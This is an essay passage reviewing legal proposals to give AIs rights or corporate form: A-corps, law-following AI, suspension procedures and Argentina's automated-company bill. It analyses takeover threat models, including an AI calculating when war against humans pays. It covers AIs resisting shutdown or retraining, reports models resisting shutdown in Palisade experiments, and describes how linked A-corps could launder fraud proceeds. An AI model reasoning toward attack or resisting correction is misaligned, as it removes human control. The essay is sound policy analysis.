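Developers could also try to build AIs that obey the law even when no one would catch them breaking it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that the law should require this, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. They would make AIs "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. By analogy, they argue, if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

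The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks the law. O'Keefe and colleagues draw on this figure and credit Salib with first suggesting the comparison. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a different attitude, in which people accept rules as a guide to how they should act. Salib and Goldstein design their proposal for AIs that behave like the bad man, while O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build AIs that behave as if they had the attitude Hart described.

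Salib and Goldstein say that their proposal goes further, because people could sue AIs and courts could take away the AIs' money or freedoms. The two approaches could work together. An AI strongly disposed to obey the law would do so even when regulators could not detect a violation. If the training failed, as O'Keefe and colleagues accept it could, the threat of penalties would still give the AI a reason to obey. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives another reason for such training: following laws written for humans could slow AIs down enough for people to monitor them and intervene.

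But if developers could reliably train AIs to obey the law, they would have solved much of the misalignment problem, and AI rights would matter less for safety. Duties without rights also might not last. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the historical precedent for this arrangement is slavery, and that people might be strongly tempted to give AIs rights once AIs became important to the economy.

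### Whether wealth would make AIs more dangerous

Private law rights would let AIs become rich, and they could spend their money on weapons or on research to improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein reply that the rights would increase the overall risk only if three conditions all hold. The AI must have moderate power when it receives the rights. It must be able to use them to become significantly more powerful. And it must gain so much power that it would lose almost nothing by going to war and would no longer benefit from trade with humans.

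The first condition excludes weak AIs, because humans could still control them. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that needed only money to become dangerous would not be weak, since it could already copy itself across the internet or persuade people to help it. But earning money lawfully is often easier than stealing it or getting it by fraud. An AI might be unable to steal $1 million without someone noticing, yet able to earn $1 billion over several years while courts protected its savings. Rights could make such an AI dangerous when it would otherwise have stayed under control.

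The rights exist to let AIs earn and spend, so the second condition will usually hold unless the duties work. The third condition is too strict because, as Salib and Goldstein say elsewhere in the article, an AI would attack if it expected to get more from war than from peace. It could expect this even if war were costly and trade still had some value.

In Salib and Goldstein's example of a war that destroys a fifth of all resources, even odds give each side an expected 40 per cent of the original total. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, it could expect 72 per cent and humans 8 per cent. It would then prefer war to an equal split, despite a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. Humans could keep the peace only by letting it have at least 72 per cent.

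If humans saw this coming, they might attack while the odds were still even, so the Thucydides Trap threatens private law rights too. Salib and Goldstein think positive-sum rights avoid the trap because trade increases the total. In this example, the total would have to grow at least fivefold for 8 per cent of it to be worth as much as 40 per cent of the original. With less growth, humans might do better by fighting early.

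Salib and Goldstein also argue that war is practically certain if AIs have no rights, so granting rights can only make war less likely or delay it. They accept that a later war might be more destructive. If it were twice as destructive, the rights would reduce the expected harm only if they made war less than half as likely. And if war were not certain without rights, perhaps because researchers found better ways to control AIs, granting them might make war more likely.

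Humans could keep war dangerous for AIs by improving their own defences. An off switch for dangerous AIs would make an attack risky even if it worked only some of the time. So would a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Salib and Goldstein think this might hurt AIs much more than people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. But the harm to people would grow as they came to depend more on trade with AIs.

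To keep trade worthwhile, people would also need skills that AIs wanted to buy. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs might help by developing brain implants that make people more capable. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi, who also favours property rights for AIs, says the main difference between their proposal and his is that they envisage AIs still wanting to employ people, for example to maintain data centres.

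The three conditions concern only war. An AI that obeyed every law might still outbid people for farmland or electricity, and none of the duties Salib and Goldstein suggest would prevent it. A legislature could tax or limit such purchases, but it would have to act before AIs owned too much.

### Rights and an off-switch

Some opponents of AI rights fear that such rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous AI. Alexander and Simon see no such problem for AIs with the legal status of corporations, as they believe Salib and Goldstein propose, because governments can dissolve the corporations they create. But dissolving a corporation ends only its legal status. If an AI managed the corporation, its software would keep running until someone stopped the computers.

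An AI with the status of a natural person is a harder case, because no government can revoke a natural person's fundamental rights. Alexander and Simon argue that a reversible suspension would restrict such an AI's liberty without violating its right to continued existence, so they compare it to quarantine or involuntary hospitalization rather than execution. A court required to choose the least restrictive way to protect the public would usually prefer suspension to deletion.

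They sketch a procedure in which a trusted monitoring AI without personhood would suspend an AI that showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AIs would then review the case, and an agent the suspended AI had chosen in advance would represent it. At later reviews, the government might have to justify keeping the AI switched off. American courts already use a similar balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the person's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the government's interest. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), written with Frédéric Pinard, they argue that balancing rights this way may suit highly advanced AIs better than product regulation or corporate governance.

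An AI that could count on being switched on again would have less reason to resist suspension. But the procedure also allows compulsory retraining, which Alexander and Simon compare to psychiatric treatment and expect to be controversial. Retraining can thwart an AI's goals as effectively as deletion, so an AI that expected to be retrained might resist suspension anyway.

The two pairs also disagree about which rights would bring peace. Alexander and Simon suggest that in life-or-death conflicts, only the rights of a natural person may reliably make cooperation rational, and they leave the full argument to a companion paper. They would have to explain why AIs should believe a promise of such rights, since Salib and Goldstein think humans would be tempted to break it. These rights would also leave out some of the most dangerous AIs. Alexander and Simon expect AIs that developers could not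 align to resist an off-switch, and would probably deny them natural personhood.

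## Who would hold the rights, and how legal scholars have responded

A court that orders a drug company to pay an AI has to know which AI to pay. An AI system can run as thousands of copies at once, each with its own instructions and memory. Salib and Goldstein's article does not say whether the rights would belong to the underlying model, to each running copy or to a group of copies that work together. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose giving them to a new kind of company, which people would own and AIs would run. (Yonathan Arbel is a law professor at the University of Alabama.)

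### What counts as one AI

Their main example is set in 2030. A user lets Claude, Anthropic's AI, improve a slow home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which consult AIs from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the new setup has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

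The FBI would want to know which person was behind each AI. Arbel and colleagues call this link thin identity. They argue that the law also needs thick identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that courts can penalise an AI as well as its owner. An employer cannot prevent every crime by its staff, so courts also punish the employee, who knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it. An AI's owner is in a similar position, since there is little point in using an AI if you have to check every step it takes.

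Salib and Goldstein imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the units that hold rights must match the goals. Whichever twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins want the same thing and don't mind which of them gets it, punishing only one of them will not deter either.

Copies of an AI could have competing interests or shared ones. Two copies of Claude told to book the same user a flight, one to Istanbul and one to Copenhagen, might be rivals, or both might be content if either flight gets booked. In 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, several models resisted shutdown more often when their instructions said that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This evidence is weak because the same instructions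 also said the model would never run again, which might have drawn its attention to the shutdown itself.

How the law defines an individual AI affects whether a promise to it has any value. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, partly to make them less likely to resist shutdown. This would reassure an AI only if the stored weights would carry on its goals. Similarly, to judge a tort claim for deletion, a court would need to know whether erasing one copy destroys an AI or only ends one of its conversations.

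### How an A-corp would work

An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, like other companies. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. A national register would list each A-corp under a unique number, with a public cryptographic key.

The matching private key works as the company's signature. The owners would give it to an AI manager, which could spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. The manager could also issue tokens, which are digital passes that carry part of its authority. In the internet example, one copy of Claude might get a token to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might get a token to spend up to $100. A shop would check the token against the register in a fraction of a second and refuse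 a purchase above the limit. Websites already prove their identity to browsers in much the same way.

Anything an AI signs with a valid key or token counts as the company's act, even if the AI has misused its authority. A court would therefore never have to decide whether the copy that signed a contract is the same AI as the copy that later carries it out. This rule suits contracts better than torts, because an AI has no reason to use its key or token when it breaks into a network. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a record of which company paid for the AI's computing time.

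Arbel and colleagues accept that many people would rather stay anonymous. They want the law to eventually require an A-corp for any AI that takes significant actions in public, and to make businesses check an AI's credentials as banks check their customers' identities. A business that failed to check might share the liability. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

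An A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Courts could make them pay more in some cases, for example if they had left the company with too little money or used it to hide fraud. Zucca's argument about cheap AI entities suggests that an owner might spread a risky business over hundreds of A-corps. Arbel and colleagues reply that each new company would cost money to register and fund. How much this would help depends on the minimum funding, which they don't specify.

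### Whether A-corps would have stable goals

None of this ensures that the AIs inside an A-corp share the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect them to do so because an AI needs computing time to pursue any goal, and the A-corp pays for it. If the manager gave full powers to an AI with different goals, that AI could spend everything. The manager could not sue, because the law would not recognise it apart from the company. The manager would therefore share full control only with AIs it trusted. If the Istanbul copy of Claude ran the company, it might let the Copenhagen copy compare taxi prices, and reward it with some computing time to use as it liked.

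Some managers would trust the wrong AI. But an A-corp whose AIs fought over its funds would soon run out of money and close, so the A-corps that survive should be those that act consistently.

This prediction is based on how human companies behave, but human companies can survive for decades while their managers disagree or enrich themselves. A rich owner could also keep a badly divided A-corp going. A bigger problem is that the argument explains only why AIs in the same A-corp would share goals. Deterrence depends just as much on different A-corps having different goals, and the argument gives no reason to expect that.

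Suppose copies of one model run two A-corps and care only about the companies' combined wealth. One company commits a fraud that brings in $5 million and passes the money to the other as payment for a fictitious service. The victims sue and take the first company's remaining $1 million. Together, the two companies are still $4 million better off. Courts can reverse transfers made to cheat creditors, but they have to trace them first. The A-corps could trade fast enough to move the money many times before a case began.

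### What the AI would have to lose

The original argument for AI rights was that an AI with its own earnings would lose them in a war. But an A-corp's earnings belong to its human owners. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner who disliked an AI's private goals might take all the company's assets as dividends and close it. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead pay the AI a salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals.

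In Salib and Goldstein's game of repeated trade, an AI earns 3 units a round and needs 1,667 rounds to gain more than it would from a successful attack. If its salary were 5 per cent of that, it would earn 0.15 units a round and need 33,334 rounds. Without a salary, no amount of trade would be enough. Human workers can often get a raise by threatening to leave, but an AI could not take the company's chips with it, and the owner could replace it with another model.

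Penalties would have the same weakness. If an AI's only goal is to keep a warehouse stocked, the threat of a fine on the company can deter it, even though a human owns the warehouse, because a fine would make stocking it harder. If the AI's goal is to find prime numbers and the job gives it no computing time for that, a fine wouldn't affect its goal, so the threat wouldn't deter it. Fines would therefore work best on AIs whose goals are close to their owners' goals, but Salib and Goldstein designed the rights for AIs whose goals conflict with human ones. An A-corp could sue a rival that wiped its servers, but the AI would have no claim if the A-corp's owner wiped them.

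Arbel and colleagues also consider an AI that obeys the law while it is weak and attacks once it is rich. They reply that an A-corp keeps its wealth where courts can see and seize it, and that other A-corps would help stop a rogue one because they profit from order. Neither safeguard would work against an AI that could ignore the courts and had other A-corps on its side.

A slower danger is that A-corps might come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that a few AI companies might otherwise take most of the profits, and that governments could tax A-corps or keep them out of critical sectors. Both measures depend on people keeping political control. A-corps would presumably be as free as other American companies to spend on political speech, so applying Salib and Goldstein's suggested ban on political investment to them would require a special rule.

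### Routes through existing company law

Some lawyers think an AI could already control a company without any human owner. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2015 that a person could set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it must do whatever a certain program decides, and then resign as its only member. The uniform statute that many states have adopted dissolves such a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the agreement could override that rule.

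An AI that controlled such a company would have more than an A-corp could give it, because no owner could take the profits. But nobody would have to disclose who had set the company up or which AI ran it. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies run by algorithms would mostly be useful for crime and that lawmakers should therefore ban them. He also feared that these companies would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that a government could refuse unregistered AIs access to its markets and to computing power.

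Ordinary corporations leave less room for this. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be natural persons. But Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which software can govern under rules recorded on a blockchain. Tennessee is also one of the four states that bar legal personhood for AI, but its two laws can coexist because the legal person is the organization and not the software.

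For the same reason, bans on AI personhood would probably not stop a state from creating A-corps, though much would depend on how the bans were worded. They would block Salib and Goldstein's original proposal, in which an AI would hold the rights directly. Ohio's bill would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers.

### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentine President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to create something close to an A-corp, an "automated company" run entirely by AI agents. Existing Argentine law requires a company's partners to be humans or legal persons that humans represent, according to the newspaper El Cronista. An automated company would have to declare its automation in its charter and put the word "Automatizada" in its name, and it would pay from its own assets for harm its AIs caused. Arbel, Goldstein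 and Salib discuss the bill in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

Milei defended the idea in the *Financial Times*. Days later the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AIs a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply in CLS Blue Sky Blog that AIs are entering those systems anyway, and that it is better if they have names and assets that courts can reach. They agree that Argentina's bill falls short, because it has no register of keys and does not require owners to identify themselves, so a victim might not know which company to sue. Their reply is convincing about anonymous AIs but less so about power, because a fully traceable company could still lawfully gain a great deal of influence.

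Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reported doubts about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. At a hearing on 19 August, Daniel Bensusán, the committee's vice-chair, objected that nobody would be held responsible for any harm, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026).

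The government then gave up on companies with no human involvement. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, said that someone would have to take responsibility for each automated company. The responsible party could be a human or another legal person, and would need the skill to control the automated systems. Unless the final text requires humans to run that legal person, one automated company could be responsible for another.

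On 29 August, Beraza (2026) reported in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* that the government was negotiating changes to the reform to win votes. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies, but it would hold humans responsible and require the companies' real owners to be identified. This bill is closer than the reform to what Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want.

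### What scholars dispute

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan makes a general case for keeping a human responsible, arguing that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. The abstract of her paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. For two thousand years the law has treated some nonhuman things as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers, but these have always acted through human officeholders whom courts could find, question, prosecute and replace.

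Rajagopalan tests five kinds of liability, including negligence and product liability, and finds that all of them fail when nobody can identify an AI's developer or the person who deployed it. Making the AI a legal person would not help, she argues, because it would still have no representative or assets, and nobody would have a way to stop it. She would instead adapt the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. AIs would need registration, identification and verification, someone able to pay for harm, records covering their full lifecycle, and a way to suspend them.

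The A-corp already includes much of this. The main disagreement is over supervision, because Arbel and colleagues doubt that humans can watch capable AIs closely enough for human liability to be enough. Rajagopalan's criticism applies less to Salib and Goldstein's original proposal than to personhood alone, since their AIs would own assets. But her own proposal is about who pays after an accident. It doesn't address Salib and Goldstein's question of whether an AI gains more from peace than from war, because an AI with a registered and insured owner could still have strong reasons to resist deletion.

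A different objection is that rights should depend on emotions. In *Who Has Rights?*, the law professor Cass Sunstein argues that the capacity for emotion is necessary and sufficient for having rights. On his view, an AI that only imitated emotions would get no legal rights, and one that really had them would at least have a right to be free from cruelty and abuse. Taken literally, this would rule out Salib and Goldstein's proposal for any AI without emotions.

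Sunstein's view would also rule out rights for corporations, which feel nothing. But he is presumably thinking of rights that a being has for its own sake, whereas a company's rights, like those Salib and Goldstein propose, exist because they are useful to people. On that reading, the two views are compatible. Sunstein's would even protect an AI that could suffer but had nothing to sell. He accepts that no evidence could settle the question, and offers his view as a picture readers may or may not find appealing.

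Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale think the comparison with corporations is a reason to refuse AIs rights. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), they argue that corporate rights have mostly harmed workers, consumers and voters by giving capital more influence over politics and law. They expect rights for machines to help AI companies avoid responsibility. Their paper predates Salib and Goldstein's first draft and does not respond to it. Their warning about political influence applies both to the A-corp and to an AI that owned itself, but their warning about responsibility applies more to the A-corp, which would limit its owners' liability.

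Several scholars respond directly to Salib and Goldstein, including Assadi, O'Keefe and colleagues, and Alexander and Simon. In their paper with Pinard, Alexander and Simon compare treating advanced AIs as property, as legal persons like corporations, or as persons with rights that no government can revoke. They tentatively favour the last for some future AIs because they doubt that corporate status would last. An A-corp would be even less secure, since its owner could close it without a legislature's approval.
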